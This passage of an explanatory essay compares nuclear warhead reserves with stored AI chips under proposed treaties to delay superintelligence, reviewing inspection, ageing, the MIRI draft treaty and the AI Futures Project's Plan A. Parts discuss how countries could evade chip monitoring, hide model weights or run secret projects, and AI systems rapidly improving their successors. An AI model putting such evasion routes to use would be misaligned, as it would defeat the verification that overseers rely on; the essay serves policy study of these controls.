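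A's lead is largest when only A has a reserve. After eight months, A has loaded its whole reserve, while B has made 50 new warheads. B would need more than six years to close the gap of 750, even if A built nothing new. If both countries have reserves, B catches up 11 months after A began loading. But this undoes the disarmament, because each country then has 1,000 deployed warheads, up from 200.

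The last row of the table, which favors destroying both reserves, assumes that neither country cheats. Suppose both promise to destroy their 800 stored warheads, but A hides 300 and later loads them at 100 a month. B faces the same lead of 300 when it starts to respond. It could have closed that gap in three months with its old reserve, but needs 30 months with only its factory. Keeping legal reserves therefore allows a bigger open race but makes secret warheads less valuable. The choice depends partly on how well inspectors can find hidden warheads, which is what they are least able to do.

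If B puts 100 of its 200 warheads on submarines that A can't find, those 100 would survive an attack however many warheads A deploys from its reserve. B could still devastate A in return, so A couldn't attack safely, though A's lead might worry B's generals and politicians.

B's reserve needs protection too. If all 800 stored warheads are in one depot, A could destroy the whole reserve with one or two warheads. If B spreads them over 20 depots, A would need about 40. But inspectors who visit those depots to give early warning of an upload also learn exactly where to aim. Rodgers and Williams draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found throughout arms control that an inspection that shows a country is complying may also reveal how to attack it. More depots reduce this problem but cost more to inspect and guard.

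Factories matter little in the first months of an upload, when countries are returning reserve warheads to service, but they matter more once the reserves are empty. A country that can make 50 warheads a month will then pull ahead of one that can make ten. A treaty that balanced reserves but didn't cover factories would leave this advantage in place. Schelling's schedule would reflect both reserves and production capacity, since it would list how many warheads each country could field after one month, one year and five years.

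The model leaves out politics, conventional forces, missile defences and doubt about whether the weapons would work. It also makes silos less tempting targets than many real ones, which hold missiles with several warheads. If the model's silos did too, A could destroy the same number of warheads by attacking fewer silos.

### Does a reserve make the other side keep one?

Many governments without nuclear weapons see a reserve as evidence that the owner doesn't intend its cuts to last. Harald Müller, a German scholar whom Ford quotes, made a similar criticism of virtual arsenals. He thought that if they became permanent, they would keep alive the belief that nuclear war could come at any time and preserve a group of "arsenal-keepers" with an interest in preventing complete abolition.

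In a 2008 study of the obstacles to abolition, George Perkovich and James Acton reported that some disarmament campaigners consider hedging unfair because countries that had already built weapons would keep a privileged position. But according to Ford, they also treat some hedging as probably unavoidable. By one count in 1997, about 40 countries were technically able to build nuclear weapons. The political scientist Sagan praised Perkovich and Acton's work on verifying very small arsenals, but he thought they focused too much on the final stage of disarmament and so drew attention away from whether the nuclear-armed states were meeting their present duties under the NPT.

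Ford distinguishes countries that could build a bomb because they have reactors and good engineers from those that maintain the ability as a policy. No treaty can remove the knowledge that comes with an advanced nuclear industry. But a country that keeps working warheads in reserve has chosen to do so, and other governments can reasonably ask it to justify that choice.

A rival may respond to a reserve stockpile by keeping one of its own. American officials have pointed to Russia's warhead factories as a reason to store warheads, while Russian officials have pointed to the stored warheads as a reason to distrust American cuts. Waltz expected countries with virtual arsenals to "worry incessantly" about rebuilding more slowly than their rivals. They might then compete in assembly lines and loading crews instead of deployed warheads. That would be less dangerous than competing in missiles on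 alert, but it would still make each side better at reversing its disarmament.

The 2018 American policy review claimed the opposite, that the reserve discourages rivals from starting an arms race. China has enlarged its arsenal considerably since then, despite the American reserve. Ford suspects that American weakness in production encouraged Russia and China to build up, because they know the United States would struggle to make many new warheads. He may be right, but China also has reason to worry about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so we can't tell from its build-up how much the reserve or weak American production influenced it.

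### What happened when countries could reverse course

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958 without a formal agreement. Schelling considered this real arms control, because each country would probably resume testing if another did. The expectation of a reply didn't stop the Soviet Union from resuming on 1 September 1961. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks later but took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere.

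In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. The American military chiefs wanted the country to stay ready to resume such tests. President Kennedy agreed to this and other safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States eventually gave up its special preparations for atmospheric tests, and the treaty is still in force. This is probably the clearest case of a hedge that helped a government accept a limit and then became unnecessary. However, a test site kept ready doesn't threaten a rival's missiles the way reserve warheads could.

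India and Pakistan came closest to having virtual arsenals. In 1993 James Woolsey, then head of the CIA, said both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time. India tested weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Pakistan's ability to respond was well known, but it didn't deter India. Pakistan restored the balance in 17 days, as Schell would have predicted. Neither country bombed the other's plants in the meantime, and both had promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. The episode is mildly reassuring about the race Schelling feared, but neither country was trying to rebuild an arsenal it had given up.

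Governments have attacked foreign plants that might produce weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and more recently the United States and Israel have struck Iran. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) lists the strikes on Iran among the events that made this year's NPT conference difficult. These attacks support Schelling's view that the ability to build a bomb can invite attack. But none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attacks are weak evidence of how two rivals would act if both had warheads on submarines.

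Rodgers and Williams made the most direct attempt to compare flexible agreements with strict ones. Governments want limits that last, they argue, but they also want to be able to change course if their security worsens. The stricter the limits, the harder it is to hedge, and the less likely governments are to accept them. They call this the irreversibility paradox. To see how governments had dealt with it, they examined six cases:

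- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the INF Treaty
- the unilateral American and Soviet cuts in short-range weapons of 1991
- the US-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium
- New START
- the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

They concluded that more flexible agreements last longer, because legislatures find them easier to approve and governments can adapt to new circumstances. This is plausible, but the six cases don't support it very well. The INF Treaty was among the strictest, eliminating a whole class of missiles, and it lasted 31 years. New START gave both countries more freedom and had a fixed end date, and it lasted 15. The Iran deal was also flexible in important ways, since it let Iran keep enriching uranium, and the United States left it after three years.

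Their main example of a lasting agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining. Even in the best year for reporting, only 98 of 185 parties submitted the information they were supposed to share. A treaty can last for decades partly because it has no good way of exposing violations, so its age doesn't show that it restrained anyone.

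Withdrawal clauses don't explain the differences either. Rodgers and Williams note that the INF Treaty, New START and the Biological Weapons Convention all contain the same clause. Some participants in the 2022 Wilton Park meeting suggested leaving these clauses out of disarmament treaties, so that a government could leave only by openly breaking the law. That might discourage governments from leaving, but the American debates suggest it would also make some refuse to join.

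A right to withdraw also differs from a stock of warheads, because the right lets a government stop obeying a treaty, while the stock determines how much it can do in the following months. Rodgers and Williams treat flexibility mainly as a legal and political matter, so their study can't show whether stored warheads make agreements last. They describe their choice of cases as a "first cut" and suggest closer comparisons, such as between START and New START.

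Six cases would be too few to settle the matter even with a better measure of flexibility. Changes in relations between the parties could explain most of the failures, as Rodgers and Williams argue for the INF Treaty. The sample also leaves out agreements that governments never concluded, such as START III, so it can't show how often a demand for irreversible cuts prevents a treaty. None of the six agreements limited stored nuclear warheads, and no two nuclear-armed rivals have ever raced to reload warheads from their reserves during a crisis.

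## How long do stored warheads and stored AI chips stay useful?

A country can redeploy its reserve warheads only if they still work. Most will if technicians keep replacing the parts that decay, and the plutonium pit seems to last for many decades. Proposals to limit advanced AI by treaty raise a similar question about AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models, because a country might store surplus chips instead of destroying them. A stored chip would probably still work after several years, but it would lose most of its value if everyone else kept building new ones.

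### Tritium and other short-lived parts

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a warhead's reservoir loses about 5.5 percent of its tritium each year. About three quarters is left after five years, and about a third after 20. The tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so worsens the gas's performance further.

SRNL's *Tritium Stewardship*, from the national laboratory at Savannah River, explains that neutrons from the fusion of tritium gas split more plutonium before the pit blows itself apart. Without enough tritium, the warhead's first stage may be too weak to set off the second. The US Energy Department stated in 1999 that none of the country's weapons would work as designed without tritium, according to Lyncean Group (2020). Technicians therefore have to keep replacing the tritium reservoirs.

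The United States leaves part of its reserve without tritium because the gas is scarce. An NNSA official writing in War on the Rocks estimated that the world has no more than 25 kilograms of commercial tritium. If each of the 1,930 American reserve warheads held four grams, a common outside estimate, the reserve would contain 7.7 kilograms and lose about 425 grams a year to decay. Replacing that loss would cost about $13 million a year at the commercial price of roughly $30,000 a gram, which is small for a weapons programme. Producing the gas is harder, because the United States has to make it in a reactor. Leaving warheads empty reduces the amount needed each year, but reactivating 1,000 of them at once would take four kilograms, more than nine times what a full reserve would lose in a year.

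High explosives, detonators and electronics also age, and the Department of Defense can remake or refurbish all of them. The W76 submarine warhead entered the stockpile in 1978, and the first refurbished W76 followed 30 years later. The department expects to replace the B61 bomb in the 2040s, when some of its reused nuclear parts will be 60 to 70 years old.

### How long do plutonium pits last?

Only about 0.14 percent of a pit's plutonium-239 decays in 50 years, but each decay knocks many neighbouring atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom inside the metal. Some of the damage repairs itself as atoms settle back. Scientists have worried that the helium might collect in bubbles until the metal suddenly starts to swell. A pit decays as fast in storage as it does on a missile.

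To predict how plutonium will age, laboratories mix in plutonium-238, which decays hundreds of times faster, so a sample accumulates decades of damage in a few years. By 2006 the American weapons laboratories had tested metal from pits 15 to 44 years old and samples artificially aged to 65 years. They found no significant change in density or strength and put the minimum lifetime at 85 years. JASON reviewed their work that year and concluded that most warhead types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The remaining types could reach the same age after simple adjustments.

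By 2012, chemists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory had artificially aged plutonium samples to the equivalent of 150 years and reported that the samples were still ageing well. This is good evidence about the metal, but weaker evidence about a complete pit in a warhead. Because the damage was accelerated, the metal also had less time to repair itself than it would have in a real pit.

JASON's next review, a short 2019 letter that NNSA (2020) sent to Congress, was more cautious. JASON saw no "impending issues", but warned that the computer models might not be valid for aged pits and that the laboratories had given pit aging too little priority. It urged the government to quickly resume making pits, because even under the best conditions some pits in the stockpile would reach 80 years old before factories could replace them. It also suggested cheaper protection, such as adjusting the boost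 gas and keeping warheads of different types and ages.

Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* criticized the letter for containing "zero new information on pit lifetimes". The criticism is fair, though NNSA and JASON had agreed that the full question was too large for one summer. The letter makes a good case for more research, but it is weak evidence that pits fail sooner than people thought in 2006.

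The newest evidence is JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026). NNSA has withheld the full study, but the public summary reports that after 2010 researchers began to see some ageing effects in plutonium as old as the stockpile's. The changes are gradual and "do not call into question present weapons performance". The laboratories should finish new assessments for each warhead type by fiscal year 2030.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* concludes from this that little, if anything, has changed since 2006. That slightly overstates the case, because the summary gives no lifetime in years and confirms effects that the earlier tests hadn't found. The group also puts the average pit at about 43 years old, so if the 100-year minimum holds, it has more than half its life left.

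### Refurbishment in the United States and Russia

The United States refurbishes a whole type of warhead when its parts wear out. NNSA reports that warheads in the current stockpile were made or last refurbished roughly 28 years ago, on average.

Russia relies more on its factories. It publishes no figures, but Western analysts have long put the rated life of its warheads at about 10 to 15 years, after which a plant takes them apart and rebuilds them. If that still holds, Russia's stockpile of about 4,400 warheads would need 290 to 440 rebuilds a year. By comparison, Pantex averaged about 160 a year when it refurbished the W76.

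If both countries closed their plants, the Russian reserve would probably become unreliable first. But a rated life is a cautious limit, and a neglected warhead might work for years beyond it. Russian workers also stay in practice by rebuilding warheads often, whereas American engineers struggled to make Fogbank again after a gap of about two decades.

### Would a chip still work after years in storage?

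AI chips fail often enough in use that their owners need spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with several types of Nvidia chip. It projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cope with failures.

Chips did worse in an older machine, the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. A study of its 18,688 chips found that they lasted about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on that study and assumes that 30 percent of computing capacity wears out each year. At a constant failure rate of 0.3 a year, about 41 percent of the chips would survive for three years. But the replacements that technicians installed in 2017 often lasted longer, so Titan is a poor guide to chips in general.

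None of these figures describes a chip that is switched off. Heat speeds up much of the wear on chips, according to *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of chip reliability. A stored chip produces no heat, but damp and corrosion could still damage the circuit boards. Nobody seems to have published failure rates for AI chips after years in storage, but a reasonable guess is that a few percent would fail each year in a dry, sealed room.

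Owners can also test a stored chip by switching it on, though under monitored storage the inspectors would have to agree. A country can't test a warhead's nuclear parts this way without exploding it.

Chips also need servers, network equipment and cooling, and manufacturers stop making parts for old models. An owner could store complete servers and strip some of them for spares. Software takes longer to become a problem. In 2025 Nvidia removed support for a generation of chips introduced in 2017 from its main programming toolkit. Older versions of the toolkit still run on those chips, so the owner could keep a copy, but might have to rewrite newer AI programs to use it.

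### What newer chips do to the value of old ones

A chip can work perfectly and still be a poor use of money or electricity. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. After three years at that rate, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much.

The table compares two older chips with their successors, using the performance, power and price estimates in Epoch AI's sales data.

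| Older chip and successor | Gain in computing per dollar | Gain in computing per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 to H100 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Google TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 3.1 times | 2.8 times |

Many data centres can't easily get more electricity. Replacing A100s with H100s gives such a centre 1.8 times the computing from the same supply, so its owner may retire chips that still work.

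The H100 went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, had largely displaced it in new sales by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Existing chips can still be useful even as their sales fall. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. When computing is this scarce, companies have a reason to keep inefficient chips running. An owner who took H100s out of storage today would probably find plenty of work for them.

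### How quickly would a reserve's share shrink?

A country that stores chips in case a rival races ahead cares about the reserve's share of world computing capacity. If the reserve stays the same size and world capacity multiplies by *g* each year, the share after *t* years is the starting share divided by *g* to the power *t*. With 2.5-fold growth a year, the share halves about every nine months. A reserve that starts at 10 percent of world capacity falls to 4 percent after one year, 1.6 percent after two and 0.6 percent after three.

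In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined performance of just over 15 million H100s. A 10 percent reserve would have equalled about 1.5 million H100s, as much as the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has now. At $25,000 each, that many H100s would cost $37.5 billion. If computing per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, the same capacity would cost about $11 billion three years later.

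Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure measures growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not of all chips in existence. But Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, so 2.5 is a reasonable approximation for both. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some evidence that growth in new capacity is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant.

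Li's higher figure, 4.6-fold, measures the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Newer chips are better at this than you would expect from their raw speed, so a reserve of old chips would fall behind faster if its owner wanted to run agents. Each case in the table starts from a 10 percent share.

| World capacity | Share halves in | After one year | After three years |
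|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.6-fold a year | 5 to 6 months | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 20 months | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Frozen, with failed chips replaced | never | 10% | 10% |
| Frozen, with failed chips not replaced | never | 13% | 21% |

If a treaty freezes production, the share hardly falls. Even if 2 percent of the stored chips failed each year, the share would still be about 9.5 percent after three years. In the last row, working chips fail at Titan's rate and stored ones don't fail at all, so the share doubles in three years as everyone else's chips wear out. Titan's failure rate is probably too high for modern chips, but the share would still rise with a lower one. A reserve's value depends much more on whether production continues than on how well its owner stores it.

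Stored chips lose share both because newer chips are better and because buyers spend more on them. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar split in the largest systems, where the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

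Delays also shrink a reserve's share of computing power while others are building. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build. If a country stored its chips but demolished the building, a 10 percent reserve would fall to a 1.6 percent share by the time it was running again. Under a freeze, the same delay would barely reduce its share.

Stored warheads lose value mainly as their materials age, whereas stored chips lose value mainly because of what others build. Rivals can reduce the value of stored warheads too, for example by building more silos or better missile defences, but nuclear arsenals grow slowly. China's has taken about five years to double, by outside estimates. A stored W76 can also still destroy the same city however many warheads China has.

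### Better methods for old chips

A stored chip will never do more calculations per second than when new, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. The price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Better chips explain perhaps a factor of two. Most of the rest probably came from better models and software, though lower profit margins may have contributed.

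Better training methods can make stored AI chips more useful over time, and stored warheads have no comparable way to improve. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, for example, the same chips could do 27 times as much useful training after three years. A reserve that needs 90 days to train a certain model today would then need a little over three days.

Better methods don't restore the reserve's lost share, because rivals can use them too, on larger and newer fleets. A country that wants to keep up with those rivals still has only a 0.6 percent share. But if the worry is that someone might train a dangerous model at all, what the reserve can do in total matters more than its share, and the reserve becomes more dangerous each year it sits in storage. A production freeze would preserve the reserve's share, but better methods would still increase what it could do.

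Old chips won't get the full benefit of new methods, which often save work by using less precise numbers in formats that older chips may not handle efficiently. The A100, for example, has no hardware for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that the H100 introduced. Newer models may also need more memory than an old chip has.

A freeze might slow the improvement too, especially if it also restricted the use of existing chips. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If researchers had less computing for experiments, the threefold yearly gain in this example would probably be too high.

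## Would stored AI chips work as insurance against a failed treaty?

No treaty limits AI chips today. Researchers have published several proposals for one since 2025, but they disagree about whether countries should destroy their surplus chips, store them or keep using them. A country might want to store chips in case a treaty collapses or a rival cheats, much as the United States stores warheads in case relations get worse.

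### Why a treaty would leave spare chips

The proposals aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Companies use AI chips to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. If a treaty banned large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, many development chips would lose their main use. Companies might soon use some of them to meet growing customer demand.

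A government could destroy the idle chips, which is the hardest choice to reverse. It could put them in monitored storage, where inspectors check that they stay switched off. Or it could let their owners run them for permitted purposes. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were computing, which is much harder than checking whether they are switched on.

### Gathering chips in monitored sites

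Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty with notes on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence because it fears human extinction.

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to stay outside the sites could hardly break the ban.

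Chips in the monitored sites would normally keep working, for example by running existing models. If inspectors couldn't be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Storage in this draft therefore makes up for poor verification rather than insuring the owner. Many chips might still be stored at first. Scher and colleagues think owners could bypass remote monitoring on current chips, and that secure monitoring features will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, chips would need inspectors on site or would have to stay off.

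Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the chips and closing the factories. A country that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to make the equipment, which would give other countries far longer to stop it. They decided the extra time wasn't clearly worth the loss of all AI chips, because they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them. They admit they may not have struck the best balance. Their choice depends on inspection methods that are still at an early stage.

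### Destroying a share of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches an agreed level of ability. Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive treaty would be better, because it would leave those chips available for useful work such as safety research. But inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than that a working chip isn't being used to develop AI.

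The deal requires each country to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate this to within 5 percent, partly because countries probably won't start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist. That may be optimistic, since two published estimates of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei made in 2025 differ by 50 percent, and China might not trust records from American chipmakers.

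A small miscount matters more when a treaty eliminates a larger share of the chips. Suppose your rival has 100 chips that you know about and 5 that you missed. The treaty requires it to destroy 90, so you expect it to have 10 left. It actually has 15, which is 50% more than you intended.

| Chips the treaty should leave | Chips the rival really has | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 10 percent |
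| 10 | 15 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 10 | 100 percent |
| 1 | 6 | 500 percent |

Before the cut, the missing chips were less than 5 percent of the rival's stock. After it destroys 90, they are a third.

This objection is strong against destroying nearly everything but weak against a moderate cut. Even in the 90-chip case, the rival has lost about 86 percent of its real stock, which would slow it considerably. The miscount does more harm if the treaty is meant to leave the two countries evenly matched.

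### Holding chips hostage

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, combines destroying AI chips with keeping a small reserve. Under Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", with development spread over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

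Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, summarises the steps. The two governments find existing chips, mostly from their size, power use and sales records, and expect to trace 98.5 percent of them. Owners move these chips to data centres that both countries can inspect, and factories send new chips there too. Companies then keep developing AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which the two governments raise together.

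Plan A lets countries build many more chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that governments can guard chips much more easily than new methods, which would leak to secret projects. More computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. But if the deal collapsed, the extra chips, which the co-author calls "dry tinder", would leave both countries racing again with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

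Plan A would put the new data centres where their owners can't defend them. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips as it left, so that the other couldn't seize them. The co-author calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". If the sites were farther from the rival, a country might fight to keep its chips, or neither side might bother to destroy them. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes another option, in which each country controls switches that can disable the other's chips.

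Both countries would also keep agreed stashes in "cold storage", and these stashes would survive the collapse. They would hold a smaller amount of computing power, divided roughly as the world's chips were before the deal, and might include safer models and chips built to run only those models. The stashes are the closest thing in these proposals to a nuclear reserve, though the countries would agree on their size in advance, which the United States and Russia never did for stored warheads.

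The arrangements for failure matter a great deal because the plan's team thinks an international slowdown could well fail. The co-author cites a colleague's estimate that it has about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years.

### Would a country really destroy the chips?

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, supports the basic idea of a slowdown but doubts that this part would work. The main danger is that AI systems might rapidly improve their own successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips would make this process about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold in the deal's first three years, so a process that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033. By 2040, after another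 100-fold increase, it might take less than a day.

Inspectors would therefore have to catch a violation within days, and the other country would have to act almost immediately. The cheating country could also copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, before it lost its chips. It would then have a head start in the race to rebuild.

Forethought worries most about whether leaders would actually destroy a rival's chips. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from destroying its rival's chips, since it would lose its own in return. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Of the chips in cold storage, the United States has 80 percent and China has 8 percent. If China carried out its threat to destroy American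 chips and lost its own in return, its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

On the same figures, an American president might have a reason to let the deal fail, because a collapse would restore the country's tenfold lead. But the sacrifice would be enormous. The world's computing power grows about 10,000-fold over the decade, so a reserve the size of the whole 2030 stock would be only 0.01 percent of the 2040 stock.

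A government truly afraid of losing control of AI might still accept that loss. But presidents change, and Forethought thinks even a few days of hesitation could be fatal. It suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would require a lot of trust in the technology the treaty is meant to restrain.

The host countries might refuse as well. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that host governments have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees. Canada, for example, would accept Chinese data centres that its closest ally might one day attack.

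Forethought prefers halting chip production at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to remove valuable chips that already existed. In the discussion of its release, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S, a complete halt, "might even be better than Plan A". The co-author of *Five counterintuitive insights* disagrees, because a halt could collapse too, and the world would have learned less about safety in the meantime.

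### What the nuclear record suggests

Under the Moscow Treaty and New START, a warhead stopped counting toward the limit when a crew moved it to a depot. An AI treaty that limited only the chips in operation would have the same problem, since an owner could comply by switching chips off. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting a surplus or broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

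Russia complained about return potential because the United States kept missiles with room for its stored warheads. For chips, the equivalent of that room is data-centre space that still has power and cooling. By the method Semenov used for warheads, a country that stored a million chips but kept power for 300,000 could restart only 300,000 until it built more power capacity. A treaty could therefore limit the usable reserve by restricting the power supply, which inspectors can check more easily than a chip's software.

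Countries would probably argue about conversions as well. Russia doubted that the United States' converted Trident tubes and B-52s would stay converted. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could require slow connections between chips, which would let them run existing models but make it hard to train new ones. A rival would ask how quickly the owner could replace the cables. This conversion would probably be quicker to reverse than a missile tube's, because data centre technicians replace cables all the time.

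Factories are a second reserve, and they matter more for chips than for warheads. At the recent growth rate, chip factories add more computing capacity in a year than the world had when the year began. At the production rate Congress ordered, American pit factories would need decades to match the country's reserve of warheads. Rules for stored chips would therefore achieve little unless they also covered production.

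The MIRI draft would let the treaty's council cap production, so that factories could replace worn-out chips but not build up a stockpile. It is stricter about sales of chipmaking machines than about sales of chips, in case a country builds factories under the treaty and then leaves. Forethought points out that Plan A would have to destroy the factories too, or a cheating country could soon replace its chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing could be sure of that supply in a crisis, which gives both another reason to store chips.

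### Where chips differ from warheads

When a reader of Greenblatt's proposal suggested START and New START as models, another called this a bad analogy. A surplus warhead has no economic use unless someone turns its uranium into reactor fuel, but even an old chip can do useful civilian work, so destroying it is a loss. A commenter replied that the difference is worth keeping track of but doesn't make the analogy bad, and that people unfamiliar with the START treaties would benefit from learning about them.

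The reply is right, because the lessons of START are about counting, inspecting and reversing, and these problems don't depend on what an item is worth. But the objection does show why an idle reserve of chips would be hard to maintain. Most chips belong to companies, which, unlike governments storing warheads, would lose income by keeping them switched off. These companies would press their governments to let them use the chips, and Forethought cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls as a preview.

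This makes permitted use more attractive than storage, since the chips would cover their own costs until a government needed them. But a company with working chips has power, staff and software ready, so it could break the treaty sooner than one whose chips were in a warehouse. Its chips would also be harder to inspect. To verify a stored warhead, inspectors need to know that it is genuine and where it is. With a working chip, they would also need to know what it is doing, because it can switch from a permitted task to a banned one without moving.

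The United States and Russia had arsenals of similar size, which made equal limits acceptable to both. AI chips are much less evenly divided. Suppose the United States has 80 percent of the world's chips and China has 8 percent, as in Plan A's stashes, and each destroys 90 percent of what it has declared. For every 100 chips in the world before the cut, the United States would keep 8 and China would keep 0.8. If each had also hidden chips equal to another 5 percent of its stock, the United States would have 12 and China would have 1.2. The hidden American chips alone would be five times China's legal total, so China has more to fear from a miscount. It might also reject equal percentage cuts because they would preserve a tenfold American lead.

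A stored warhead contains almost everything it needs to explode, but a chip is useless without a model to run. A government could destroy all its chips but secretly keep copies of its model weights, and inspectors could never prove that it had kept none. In this respect, weights are more like knowledge of how to build a bomb than like a plutonium pit.

AI chips need electricity to run, which makes cheating harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, partly from their power use. A country that restarted a large reserve would probably not keep it secret for long, whereas satellite images don't show how many warheads are on a missile.

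### What would the reserve protect against?

Stored chips would be most valuable if the treaty had stopped production and then collapsed openly. If factories had kept running for several years, the reserve would help little in a race.

Insuring against a secret project would take a much smaller reserve. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a median estimate that a well-run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, and its author thinks an American one could probably do about the same. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team is still very uncertain about such projects. If the estimate is right, a reserve of 2 percent would be four times the size of the hidden project, although the project might have been running for years before anyone noticed.

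Chips already in use for permitted tasks could provide the same protection without needing to be restarted. Destroying nearly all chips would remove that protection. If a treaty eliminated 99 percent of the declared chips, a secret project with 0.5 percent of the original total would have half as many chips as remained in legal use.

Reloaded warheads can restore a balance without anyone firing them, but a country that used its reserve chips to race would be building the superintelligence the treaty was meant to prevent. If superintelligence is as hard to control as Scher and colleagues believe, a second country rushing to build it would add to the danger. They recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that mainly fears being overtaken has good reason to store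 chips in case that happens. A reserve would be less useful to a government more worried about the technology itself, except perhaps for running existing models that help it find the secret project or defend against it.
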